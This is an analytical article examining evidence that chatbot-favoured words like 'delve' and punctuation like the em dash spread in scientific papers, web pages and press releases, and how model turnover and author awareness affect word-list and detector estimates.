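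The argument is good, but it depends on dating the turn to within a month or two. The busiest month in the data had 24,226 papers. If a word appears in 200 of 20,000 abstracts, or 1 percent, chance alone typically moves that count by about 14 in either direction, so one low month could be an accident. OpenAI also has a version of GPT-4 Turbo dated 9 April, a month before GPT-4o, although most authors who submitted in April had probably written their papers before it was available. Early awareness is still the better explanation for a turn in April, but that doesn't show that awareness caused the rest of the decline, which continued long after GPT-4o came out.

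PubMed is less suited to this question because the delay between writing a biomedical paper and publishing it in a journal varies from paper to paper. Even a sudden change of habit in April 2024 would appear in PubMed as a gradual decline over many months, much as a slow switch to newer models would. Kobak and colleagues updated their analysis in July 2025 with six more months of data, and calculated the excess for each month rather than each year. The finer intervals help, but they don't remove the delay.

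Geng and Trotta also found that "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT favours too, kept rising in arXiv abstracts after April 2024, while "is" and "are", which it tends to avoid, kept falling. They had pointed out "significant" in an earlier paper, but that paper had only 11 citations when they compared citation counts, against 87 and 58 for the two papers by Liang and colleagues. Geng and Trotta suggest that fewer authors had heard of these words' link to ChatGPT, and that a word as ordinary as "significant" wouldn't arouse suspicion anyway.

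The same facts fit the other explanation if newer models dropped "delve" and kept "significant". Citations are also a poor measure of what authors had heard, since most people learned about "delve" from social media and the press. And a word's reputation doesn't always predict whether its use will fall. "Underscore" is among the best-known chatbot words, yet it tops the list of surges. "Signify" and "endeavor" rose and then dropped, although neither was in the word lists that Geng and Trotta compare. Kousha and Thelwall guess that "underscore" sounds normal enough to be left alone. That would reconcile "underscore" with the reputation explanation, but it wouldn't explain the drop in "signify".

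Authors can make these words less common in their text by adding a sentence to the prompt, instead of deleting them by hand. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o-mini revise abstracts, once with a simple request and once with an added instruction not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". The instruction made these words less common in the output but didn't eliminate them. The experiment doesn't show how many authors used such instructions.

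### What do newer models write?

The most direct way to test the models is to give them all the same text. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic rewrite the abstracts of 2,000 arXiv papers from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The oldest model was GPT-3.5 and the newest came out in December 2025. Each model rewrote the abstracts twice, once after a short request to revise the text and once after long instructions to act as a professional academic editor.

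The newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate" in their rewrites. No author had edited these rewrites, so the change must have come from the models. This confirms the second prediction of the model explanation and means "delve" would have become rarer by 2025 even if no author had known of its reputation.

Less conspicuous words reversed as well. In real arXiv abstracts, "together" fell well below its earlier trend and then rose rapidly, and in the rewrites the older and newer models had opposite preferences for it. "This" also fell and then rose. "Furthermore" rose sharply and then returned almost to its former path. Nearly all the models tested favour it, but GPT-5 nano doesn't, so the return could mean that authors had switched to models like it. Authors might also have removed "furthermore" out of embarrassment, but that wouldn't explain the changes in "together", because the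 word had no bad reputation and deleting suspicious words wouldn't make it more common.

Geng and colleagues then estimated which models' habits were present in real abstracts. For each word they calculated an excess ratio from the trend before 2022, and they treated this ratio as a mixture:

observed / predicted ≈ h + s₁ · m₁ + s₂ · m₂ + …

h is the share of text that people wrote, s₁ is the share that the first model processed, and m₁ is the rate at which that model uses the word divided by the rate at which people use it. One word isn't enough to estimate several unknown shares, so they looked for the shares that best fitted 2,741 words at once. The share resembling GPT-3.5 rose and later fell, as one would expect if authors switched to other models. The estimates for individual models are uncertain because the models' outputs are so similar. Several of the models tested were also small,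 cheap versions, and authors may have used others.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) shows more clearly how abruptly a vocabulary can change. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018. They trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, and set each to wrongly flag 1 percent of human abstracts.

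A detector trained only on a company's earlier versions usually worked on the next one. It caught at least 85.5 percent of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. But it caught only 26.6 percent for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and 3.8 percent for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, released a year later. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from the nearest earlier version. Across all 253 pairs of versions, detectors transferred less well between versions whose vocabularies differed more (rank correlation −0.85). A simpler detector based only on word frequencies failed on the same versions.

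This is strong evidence that models' favourite words can change suddenly, but it is little help in explaining the spring of 2024. Detectors trained on earlier versions still worked for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so the vocabulary of OpenAI's models can't have changed much overall at that time. A few rare words could still have disappeared without affecting this result. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the difference between vocabularies on a scale from 0, for identical frequencies, to 1, for no words in common. If one model used "delves" 183 times per million words, as ChatGPT-3.5 did in Juzek and Ward's test, and the next never used it, the difference would grow by only about 0.00009. The large change in vocabulary with GPT-5 came too late to explain the lower use of "delve" in most papers from 2025.

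Author awareness therefore best explains why the notorious words began to decline so early, and newer models best explain why "together" came back and why "delve" is now rare even in unedited output. We don't yet know how much each contributed to the drop in 2025. Finding out would require knowing which models authors used each month and comparing the unedited output with the papers they submitted.

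### How a word list loses its sensitivity

Either explanation breaks the link between the number of papers with "delve" and the number that passed through a chatbot. If α is the model share, meaning the fraction of papers that are model-processed, then the fraction of papers with a "delve" from a chatbot is roughly

α · a · (1 − d)

where a is how often the model puts the word into a paper it processes, and d is how often the author takes it out again. Suppose that at first 10 percent of papers are model-processed, the model adds "delve" to 5 percent of those, and authors never remove it. Then 0.5 percent of all papers contain a "delve" from a chatbot. Later the model share doubles to 20 percent, but a newer model adds the word to only 2 percent of the papers it processes, and authors remove half of these. The result is 0.2 percent. The count has fallen by 60 percent while the use of chatbots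 has doubled.

The decline of "delve" is not evidence that authors are giving up chatbots. Even near its peak, the word appeared in only a small share of the papers written with them. In Kousha and Thelwall's counts for 2024, most articles that contained "underscore" did not contain "delve".

A word list that replaces old words with new ones can miss papers written with older models, which stay in the literature. Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI versions in Nakajima and Mizuno's study caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites. When they ran all 23 detectors and counted an abstract as suspicious if any of them flagged it, false alarms rose from about 1 percent to 11.9 percent of human abstracts. A word list that keeps its old words and adds new ones for every model will likewise match more and more papers that people wrote unaided. These false matches are less of a problem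 for estimates of a total, as long as one subtracts the number of matches expected without chatbots.

Geng and Trotta recommend counting very common words, including those that chatbots avoid, such as "is" and "are". Authors are unlikely to notice that "is" appears slightly less often, and common words occur often enough for small changes to be measured. But when the changes are small, the result depends heavily on the assumed trend. When Geng, Dong and Poibeau repeated their estimate with 126 function words such as "the" and "of", the estimate fluctuated more than with their list of 2,741 words.

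Models can also start using common words less. Nakajima and Mizuno checked 40 of GPT-5's rewrites by hand and found that 14 used "significant" and related words less often than the original abstract. They didn't count the rewrites that used these words more often, so we don't know whether use rose or fell overall. Even so, a researcher who relies on "significant" as a marker because its use kept rising through 2024 would have to check that the models authors use today still overuse it.

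## Have the same words become more common on the open web?

The counts so far come almost entirely from scientific papers. Words that chatbots favour have also become more common on the open web, but the evidence there is weaker and doesn't show how much any single word rose. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, counted 27 such words and phrases in webpages. Together, the words and phrases were about twice as common in early 2026 as in early 2023. But most of that increase had happened by late 2023, and part of it may come from a change in the kind of pages counted.

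### Four counts from webpages

The pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves a copy of part of the web roughly once a month. The team drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of the 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in all. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024) quotes the organisation's main engineer calling the share of the web it collects "very, very small". Sites with a paywall or a login are probably underrepresented.

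The counts below include only pages dated after 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. An Oxford comma is the comma before the final "and" or "or" in a list. Negative parallelism means sentences like "it's not just X, it's Y". Each figure is a six-month average of uses per 10,000 words, and the last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Period | 27-item vocabulary | Em dash | Oxford comma | Negative parallelism |
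|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 11.94 | 5.79 | 34.04 | 0.87 |
| Late 2023 | 21.42 | 4.20 | 42.57 | 1.88 |
| Early 2024 | 25.66 | 5.32 | 46.25 | 1.90 |
| Late 2024 | 23.56 | 4.58 | 44.06 | 2.08 |
| Early 2025 | 24.79 | 6.30 | 48.35 | 2.52 |
| Late 2025 | 28.15 | 8.58 | 51.08 | 2.72 |
| Early 2026 | 26.02 | 11.19 | 55.51 | 2.36 |
| Growth factor since early 2023 | 2.18 | 1.93 | 1.63 | 2.71 |
| Growth factor since late 2023 | 1.21 | 2.66 | 1.30 | 1.26 |

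The vocabulary and the em dash both became roughly twice as common, but at different times. Two thirds of the vocabulary's increase came between the first and second halves of 2023, and its rate has barely changed since early 2024. The em dash became less common at first and passed its starting level only in 2025. Its rate in 2026 is at least nearly double its rate in any of the first four periods, while the vocabulary's rate has doubled only when compared with early 2023.

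Pew also ran every page through a detector of chatbot text. Between late 2023 and early 2026, the share of .com pages it flagged more than tripled, from 2.76 to 9.35 percent, while the vocabulary rate rose by only a fifth. One likely reason is that newer models use some of these words less, as Geng and colleagues found for "delve" and "intricate".

### How many pages, and which ones?

Only about 10 to 15 percent of the pages in a crawl have a publication date in their code, and these pages are not a random subset of the web, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Pew's page totals for different domains imply that the figures for early 2023 come from three crawls, those for late 2023 from two, and those for 2026 from seven. Three crawls contain 30,000 pages, of which perhaps 3,000 to 4,500 have a date. The team left out pages older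 than ChatGPT, which were probably most of the dated ones.

Pew doesn't say how many pages remained. If there were 400 with 500 words each, they would total 200,000 words and contain about 240 uses of the listed vocabulary, 116 em dashes and 17 negative parallelisms. One long essay with 30 em dashes would account for 1.5 of the 5.79 em dashes per 10,000 words, almost as much as the whole drop to 4.20 in the next period. The jump in vocabulary is less likely to be due to chance, because many more pages would have to differ.

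The types of pages counted may also have changed. Pages counted in the early 2023 crawls were at most about seven months old, while those counted in 2026 could be more than three and a half years old. Very recent dated pages are often news articles, while older ones may include more guides and marketing pages that stay online for years. Many newspapers leave out the Oxford comma, and journalists often use em dashes. A shift from news to marketing would produce more Oxford commas, fewer em dashes and probably more words like "vibrant" and "perfectly", which is the pattern between early and late 2023. Early chatbot text would produce the same pattern if it contained few em dashes. Counting the words separately for each type of site could help distinguish these explanations, but Pew hasn't published those counts.

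The sample keeps older pages, so the later figures also lag behind what people are publishing now. If half of the text in the 2026 figure came from earlier years and had 5 em dashes per 10,000 words, the newer half would need about 17 to give an average of 11.19. The flat vocabulary rate could likewise hide a decline in the newest pages.

Pew Research Center's chart also has no baseline from before ChatGPT. A separate Pew page with the same chart, *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, dates the spike to ChatGPT's release in its heading, but the data begin only after the release. Pew had about 150,000 pages from crawls in 2021 and 2022, and could have counted the same words in those that had dates. Without those counts, one can't tell whether the words were already becoming more common, or estimate their expected frequency q as Kobak and colleagues did for PubMed.

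### Where the word list came from

Bestvater and colleagues report that the use of words "such as 'delve,' 'interplay' or 'testament'" has more than doubled. This figure is a total for all 27 items on their list, and Pew gives no separate counts, so it doesn't show that each word doubled. The list combines rare words such as "tapestry" and "delve" with common ones such as "key" and "significant", and the common ones dominate the total.

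In PubMed abstracts from 2024, all forms of "delve" occurred only about 0.28 times per 10,000 words. A rise from zero to that rate on the web would account for 2 percent of the increase in Pew's total. The word could therefore have risen sharply and then fallen sharply on the web, as it did in arXiv papers, without visibly changing the total.

Pew doesn't name a source for the list. The closest match is Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, where volunteer editors collect typical features of chatbot text. Its "AI vocabulary" section contains 24 of the 27 items, all except "essential", "perfectly" and "significant". Both lists also have "boasts", "bolstered", "emphasizing" and "fostering" rather than the basic forms of those verbs. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quoted the guide in October 2025, well before Pew's study. The list therefore probably came from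 Wikipedia, though this is an inference.

The Wikipedia editors cite Kobak and colleagues or Juzek and Ward for many of the words, so much of the list seems to come from words that had already become much more common in scientific papers. This helps Pew's study, because it tests the words in a different collection from the one that drew attention to them. The three extra words are an exception, since we don't know why Pew added them.

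Wikipedia's editors list some of the words only in certain uses. The version of their list in defaanged's blog post *Wikipedia how to spot AI generated writing* includes "key" only as an adjective, "highlight" only as a verb and "landscape" only as an abstract noun. Pew's note mentions no such limits, so its total may include phrases such as "door key" and "landscape gardening". These uses wouldn't create a rise by themselves, but they make the total more sensitive to the mix of pages.

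The editors also sort the words by the period in which chatbots overused them, though they warn that the boundaries are rough. The group for 2023 to mid-2024 includes 19 of Pew's 27 items. Apart from some phrases about media coverage, the group for mid-2025 to mid-2026 contains only "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing". These groups are based more on the editors' experience with Wikipedia than on systematic counts, but they fit the levelling off in Pew's figures.

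### The Internet Archive study

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, avoided the problem of missing dates by treating the date of a page's first copy in the Internet Archive as its publication date. The archive has saved copies of webpages for decades, but some pages may have been online for a while before the archive first saved them.

The team aimed to sample 10,000 web addresses for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, with at most one per site. They took the longest paragraph of each page and kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words. A detector then classed the paragraphs as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. The share in the two AI categories rose from about zero before ChatGPT to roughly 35 percent in the first half of 2025.

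Pew Research Center arrived at the same number in its July 2026 crawl, where the detector flagged 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release and 10 percent of all pages. Pew describes the two results as broadly in line, but the Internet Archive figure is for pages that first appeared in early 2025, while Pew's covers pages from December 2022 to July 2026 that were still online. Dolezal and colleagues also gave every site the same weight, so a small spam site counted as much as a large newspaper. Both studies used detectors from Pangram, so they could share the same errors.

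Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram's detector after comparing it with three others, Binoculars, Desklib and DivEye. They tested each on short texts, text embedded in HTML (the code of a webpage), output from different companies' models and from older and newer OpenAI models, and text in several languages. Binoculars and DivEye were unreliable. Embedding chatbot text in HTML, for example, reduced the share that Binoculars caught from 100 percent to 88.6 percent.

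The choice between Pangram and Desklib was closer. Desklib did better across model versions, but the team preferred Pangram because it was more consistent across languages and between plain text and HTML. Neither advantage seems to matter much for this study, since the team extracted the visible text from the HTML and kept only English. Running Desklib on the same sample would have been a useful check on the 35 percent figure. After choosing Pangram, the team applied for and received a research grant from the company for the use of its detector. Pangram had no role in the study's design.

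The study also tested whether writing on the web is becoming more uniform. In a survey, 83 percent of respondents leaned towards agreeing that individual styles are disappearing. To measure similarity, the team split the opening of each text into overlapping three-character sequences and calculated how many of these sequences pairs of texts shared. Pages were slightly more similar to each other in months with more AI text, but the correlation was not statistically significant (0.24, p = 0.17).

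This result is very weak evidence about style words. Replacing "explore" with "delve" changes only a few of the hundreds of three-character sequences in a text, so the word could appear on every page on the web without visibly affecting this measure. With just under three years of monthly values, a correlation would also need to reach about 0.34 to be significant. The team did find that pages were more positive in tone in months with more AI text (correlation 0.56, p = 0.0003). The two could correlate simply because both increased over the same years, but the pages classed as AI text were also much more positive than the others.

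### Why a detector can't confirm the rise

Pew's detector flags more pages than it used to, and Pew's word counts have gone up. The detector reacts to the same features that the team counted, so the two increases are not separate pieces of evidence for the spread of chatbot text.

Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) explain in *EditLens* how the detector was trained to recognise chatbot text. They collected human texts, including reviews, news and stories, from before the release of large language models in 2022. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write similar texts from scratch and edit the human ones. They then trained a model to predict, from a text alone, how much a chatbot had changed it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pew used a free version that Pangram released for research, and counted any page that scored at least 0.2.

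A model trained this way learns whatever separates the chatbot texts from the human ones. If chatbots use "pivotal" or em dashes more often than people did before 2022, it can learn to give pages with those features a higher score. As the features spread, the share of flagged pages will tend to rise, whoever wrote them. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, classified most text from base models, which only continue a text, as human, but not text from tuned versions of the same models. Dolezal and colleagues likewise found that Pangram missed text from two old OpenAI base models. The detectors therefore detect the style that models acquire through tuning, rather than machine writing in general.

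If people read so much chatbot prose that they begin to write like it, the detector may mistake some of their writing for chatbot text, because its examples of human writing all date from before this could happen. Tests on older text wouldn't reveal the mistake. Pew's detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from 2021 and 2022, almost all of them presumably false alarms, but the false alarm rate could be higher for what people write in 2026.

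Comparing two detectors doesn't solve this if both were trained on the same kind of examples. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model, and the two detectors agreed on 96 percent of them. But both classed most pages as human, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement. If the detectors flagged about the same number of pages, each classed as human more than a third of the pages the other flagged. They agreed more closely on the overall share of pages flagged, but Pew had chosen the 0.2 threshold to match the commercial model's results.

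The detector results are still informative, because people who pick up a few words from chatbots probably don't pick up everything else the detector looks for. The differences between domains are also evidence against a general change in human writing. From early 2021 to early 2026, the flagged share rose from 1.09 to 9.35 percent on .com pages, but only from 0.57 to 1.03 percent on .edu pages, which belong mostly to American universities. If everyone were starting to write like a chatbot, the share on .edu pages should have risen more. However, those pages may simply be older on average, and their 2026 figure is based on only about 16 flagged pages out of 1,571.

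*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) counted words directly in online news instead of relying on a detector. To find the words that GPT-4.1 overuses in each language, the study had the model continue human texts and compared the continuations with matched human text. In real news articles, these words became significantly more common over time, while matched baseline words did not. This is better evidence than Pew's total that words chatbots overuse have spread beyond science, though only for news. It doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote the articles or journalists had picked up the words themselves.

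## Has the em dash become more common, and do models explain it?

The em dash (—) is the long dash that sets off a phrase or breaks off a sentence. It has become much more common since ChatGPT came out, at least in medical preprints and in press releases from the US Congress. Most of the increase came in 2024 and 2025, later than the increase in "delve". Some chatbots use it several times as often as most people do, while others never use it, so heavy use isn't an unavoidable result of learning from human text.

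### What can distort a dash count

Writers can mark the same break in a sentence with a hyphen (-), an en dash (–) or an em dash (—). Computers store these as separate characters, so a search for one misses the others.

StatsChat (2025), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that standard keyboards have no em dash key, so some people type one or two hyphens instead. Their software may then turn the hyphens into a dash. In the comments on *The Em Dash*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode, one reader describes making em dashes on an iPad by tapping the hyphen key twice, and another thinks Microsoft Word does something similar. An update to such a feature could make em dashes more common even if nobody changed how they type.

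Publishers also have their own rules for dashes. The Chicago Manual of Style omits the spaces around an em dash, the Associated Press requires them, and British publishers often print an en dash with spaces instead. The dashes in a collection of texts will therefore change if it starts to include more text from one kind of publisher.

Databases can also replace em dashes with other characters. The physician Przemysław Czuma found no em dashes when he searched PubMed. He then checked how PubMed stores text and found that it had preserved typographic punctuation in only about 0.6 percent of abstracts. PubMed, which supplied the data for the best counts of "delve," therefore can't be used to count em dashes.

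### Medical preprints and congressional press releases

Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, studied 69,632 papers from 2020 to 2025 on medRxiv, a server where medical researchers post papers before peer review. He preregistered the study, depositing his analysis plan before he calculated the main results. In the first version of each paper, he examined the Discussion section, where authors interpret their findings and where he expected chatbots to leave the clearest traces. He measured the document share, so a Discussion with one em dash counts the same as one with thirty.

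A companion study, *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026), covers 146,239 press releases from 480 congressional offices. Czuma counted em dashes per 1,000 characters, and his main measure included only those without spaces around them. Press releases often open with a place name and a spaced dash ("WASHINGTON, DC —"), so a count of all em dashes would partly measure this template.

| Year | medRxiv Discussions with an em dash | Press releases with an unspaced em dash | Unspaced em dashes per 1,000 characters of press releases |
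|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.00% | – | – |
| 2021 | 4.61% | 12.9% | 0.100 |
| 2022 | 4.00% | 12.9% | 0.104 |
| 2023 | 4.42% | 13.4% | 0.105 |
| 2024 | 8.03% | 14.7% | 0.116 |
| 2025 | 20.30% | 24.8% | 0.217 |

In medRxiv, the share of Discussions containing an em dash rose from 4.23 percent before ChatGPT's release to 11.58 percent afterwards, a difference of 7.35 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 6.94 to 7.77). The later average includes 2023, when the share was still similar to that of earlier years. If the earlier flat trend had continued, the share would have been about 4 percent in 2025, which makes the excess ratio r about 5 and the excess gap δ about 16 percentage points. Longer Discussions can't explain this, because the number of em dashes per unit of length rose 3.3-fold between the two periods.

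Czuma also looked for a rise before ChatGPT. He split the papers from January 2020 to November 2022 into two groups, before and after the end of June 2021. The groups differed by only 0.13 points, well within what chance could produce.

File conversion is a more serious concern. Czuma searched XML files, a structured text format that medRxiv creates by automatically converting each paper's PDF. If the converter used to lose em dashes and later stopped, the count would rise. Czuma considers this ruled out because em dashes barely increased in Acknowledgments, where authors have little reason to use a chatbot. The share of papers with em dashes in that section rose by only 0.24 percentage points, from 0.22 to 0.46 percent, but that means it roughly doubled. If the converter had lost half of all em dashes until 2023 and none afterwards, the share would have risen to about 0.44 percent, almost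 exactly what he found.

Other comparisons make a conversion error less likely. In 2025, 32.1 percent of the papers that declared help from generative AI had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 19.9 percent of the rest. A change in the converter would have affected both groups. This comparison wasn't part of the preregistered plan. About a fifth of the declarations found by the search software were false, but such errors would normally shrink the difference between the groups. Em dashes also increased more in Discussions than in the Results sections of the same papers.

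The congressional study used different software and found no sudden change in its text extraction at the start of 2025. The rate also rose among the 224 offices with press releases in every year, from 0.103 per 1,000 characters in 2024 to 0.192 in 2025.

Czuma had decided in advance that the change would matter in practice only if the rate after ChatGPT's release was at least 1.5 times the earlier rate. The ratio was 1.55 (95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 1.93). It only just passed because the later period includes 2023 and 2024, when little had changed, and it falls to 1.43 if each year counts equally. The study also failed one of its own quality checks. After he removed the opening place names, about 5 percent of releases still had an em dash near the start, above his limit of 2 percent, so he calls his interpretation exploratory. Most of those remaining dashes have spaces around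 them, so the main count excludes them, and leaving out the first 200 characters of every release made almost no difference.

Czuma's check doesn't rule out that software had started turning typed hyphens into em dashes. Such conversion should have made hyphens rarer, and Czuma found that, on average, they were no rarer after ChatGPT than before. But from 2024 to 2025, when almost all of the increase in em dashes happened, hyphens fell by 0.08 per 1,000 characters while em dashes rose by 0.10. Hyphens are so common that their rate moves by up to 0.2 from year to year anyway, so this drop isn't evidence of conversion either. En dashes stayed almost level, so they weren't the source of the new em dashes.

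January 2025 also brought a new Congress and a new administration, and new staff may write differently. In offices that continued from earlier years, the rise was roughly 1.9-fold for both Democrats and Republicans, which counts against the change of majority as the explanation. General staff turnover after the election remains a possible explanation.

Both studies come from one author, but others have found similar increases. Keck found that em dashes in ecology abstracts doubled between 2021 and 2025. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, counted em dashes in 1,276 essays from 143 leading newsletters on the publishing platform Substack. Their frequency rose from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in early 2026.

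### How often do models use it?

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve tuned models to write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote a second set when told to use flowing prose without markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type. In a separate experiment with four of the models, Freeburg added a direct ban on em dashes. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models, and its last column comes from the separate experiment.

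| Model | No restriction | Markdown banned | Markdown and em dashes banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 3.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

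The highest rate in Freeburg's tests was 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words, when GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000-word essays without restrictions. Under the direct ban, it still used 6.97 per 1,000 words at that length, but the ban removed about two thirds of the em dashes even from its shorter essays. That reduction and the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 contradict an article from McGill University that describes em dashes as almost entirely resistant to instructions.

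Freeburg counted em dashes in eight published essays by people and found an average of 3.23 per 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 used about 3.3 times as many, but GPT-4o was only slightly above the average and GPT-5.4 was below it. The essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 per 1,000 words, so one human writer used em dashes more often than any of the models. Whether a model overuses them depends heavily on the kind of text. Medical authors hardly used em dashes before 2024, so a chatbot that uses them in a medical paper at a rate normal for essays will stand out.

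In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers asked 27 models for five short paragraphs each. All eight Llama models again produced no em dashes, while Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, used 2.17 per 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred en dashes in Chambers's test, although it used many em dashes in Freeburg's essays. The difference may come from the prompts or from chance, since five 100-word paragraphs are a very small sample.

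Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick used no em dashes but made the same kind of break with spaced en dashes. A count of zero em dashes therefore doesn't always mean that a model avoids dashes, though Freeburg checked the two Llama models in the table and found no substitutes.

### Four dashes from a base model

Freeburg compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see whether tuning causes models to use em dashes. The base model produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned model none. Freeburg concludes that the base model had a slight tendency to use the mark, which Meta's tuning removed.

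The base model's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words comes from four em dashes in 8,186 words. If each dash occurred independently, that count would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.13 to 1.25. The tuned model used no em dashes in 9,241 words. If the two versions used them equally often, all four would still fall in the base model's text about 5 percent of the time. Em dashes often come in pairs around a phrase, and if these four were two pairs, the chance would be about 22 percent.

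The zero for the tuned model is better supported because the model also wrote about 20,000 words without an em dash in the main experiment. Including those words lowers the chance to about 0.2 percent, or 5 percent for two pairs. The small decrease is therefore probably real, although the main experiment ran the model on a different setup.

But the base model didn't overuse the mark. Even the upper end of the range, 1.25, is well below the average in the human essays. A model that reproduces its training text would be expected to use a few em dashes, because that text contains some. The comparison also can't show how OpenAI's models acquired their much higher rates, because tuning lowered the rate in Llama. Freeburg acknowledges this and notes that the base versions of the relevant OpenAI models aren't public.

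### Markdown, old books or users' taste?

Freeburg traces the habit to markdown. Models learn from large amounts of markdown text, such as software documentation, which uses hyphens to introduce list items and rows of hyphens to separate sections. On this theory, a model that learns to divide text with dashes also does so in ordinary prose, where the em dash is the only dividing dash that looks normal. Tuning then strengthens or suppresses the habit. The link is indirect, because the em dash itself has no function in markdown.

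Among the twelve models, those that used more markdown when unrestricted also tended to use more em dashes, with a rank correlation of about 0.59 calculated from Freeburg's figures. This is some evidence that one habit causes the other, but tuning could have encouraged both by rewarding answers that look organised and emphatic.

The ban on markdown is harder to interpret. Freeburg expected em dashes to survive it, since they are also ordinary punctuation. Most did in GPT-4.1, but 98 percent disappeared from Claude Opus 4.6. Freeburg attributes the difference to tuning. Markdown can then account for a high rate and tuning for a low one, so the theory is very difficult to disprove, as Freeburg concedes. A model trained on text with little markdown would provide a better test.

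In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke says that GPT-3.5 hardly used em dashes, GPT-4o used about ten times as many, and GPT-4.1 used even more. He thinks the training text changed between generations. AI companies needed more good prose and began to scan printed books, which Anthropic started doing in February 2024, according to court filings. Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar and that many of the books were old. Dashes peaked around 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with about 2.5 to 2.75 in recent decades.

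These figures are too close together to explain the change. Even if a model had learned only from books of the 1860s, copying their average rate would raise its use of dashes by at most 40 percent, far less than tenfold. GPT-4.1's rate in Freeburg's essays is three times the historical peak. Some novels reach GPT-4.1's rate. *Jane Eyre* has one dash every 90 words, or about 11 per 1,000, according to 99% Invisible. But to get its rate from unusually dash-heavy novels, a model would have to copy their punctuation and little else about them. Goedecke himself wonders why chatbots don't sound more like *Moby-Dick*. Old books may have contributed to models' use of the dash, but something else must have amplified it.

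OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave more direct evidence when the podcaster Theo Von asked him about em dashes. Chambers quotes him as saying that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes". Altman added that there were now too many. His answer suggests that the increase came from tuning rather than from the original training text. But it was a passing remark, he didn't explain how OpenAI had added them, and he was speaking only about its own models.

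Other findings fit the tuning explanation. Writer's Palmyra X4 used no em dashes in Chambers's test, while its successor used more than any other model. GPT-5.4 used far fewer than GPT-4.1, although the old books and the markdown on the web were still available for training. But new models often differ in their training text as well, so these changes don't prove that tuning was the cause.

The overuse of "delve" is often attributed to raters' preferences, on the grounds that the word is common in their own variety of English. For the em dash, Goedecke checked a collection of Nigerian English and found only about 0.2 per 1,000 words. People who typed these texts may have used hyphens instead, so the true difference from other English could be smaller, but the count gives no reason to think that Nigerian raters would favour the mark.

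The head of the blogging site Medium has suggested that his site is responsible for models' use of em dashes, because it automatically turns double hyphens into them. Goedecke objects that this conversion could at most explain why models write an em dash where people type hyphens, not why models break up sentences with dashes more often than people do.

### OpenAI's change in November 2025

Users had complained for some time that ChatGPT kept using em dashes after they asked it to stop. In November 2025, Sam Altman announced that the chatbot now obeyed this request if users put it in their custom instructions, which apply to all their chats. As heise's *Sam Altman* points out, the change did not remove em dashes from ChatGPT's default output.

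That default has since fallen in some OpenAI models, although estimates vary. Keleher asked 17 models for social media and blog posts and reported dashes as a percentage. His published code, *Em dash investigation code*, shows that this is a percentage of characters rather than words, and that each model wrote only 15 posts. At about six characters per word, including the space, GPT-5 used roughly 8 dashes per 1,000 words, GPT-5.5 about 4, GPT-5.4-mini between 2 and 3, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 7. GPT-4.1 used about 11, which is close to Freeburg's result. Keleher chose prompts that he expected to produce dashes, so the rates may be lower in other kinds of writing.

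A model's em dash count can also fall because the model has switched to another character. lalitm's *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* compares the comments that different Claude models wrote in his programs. Claude Opus 5 used double hyphens where an earlier model, Fable, used em dashes. Counting only em dashes would show a steep fall, even though the sentences still contain the same breaks.

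### Did the em dash rise later than "delve"?

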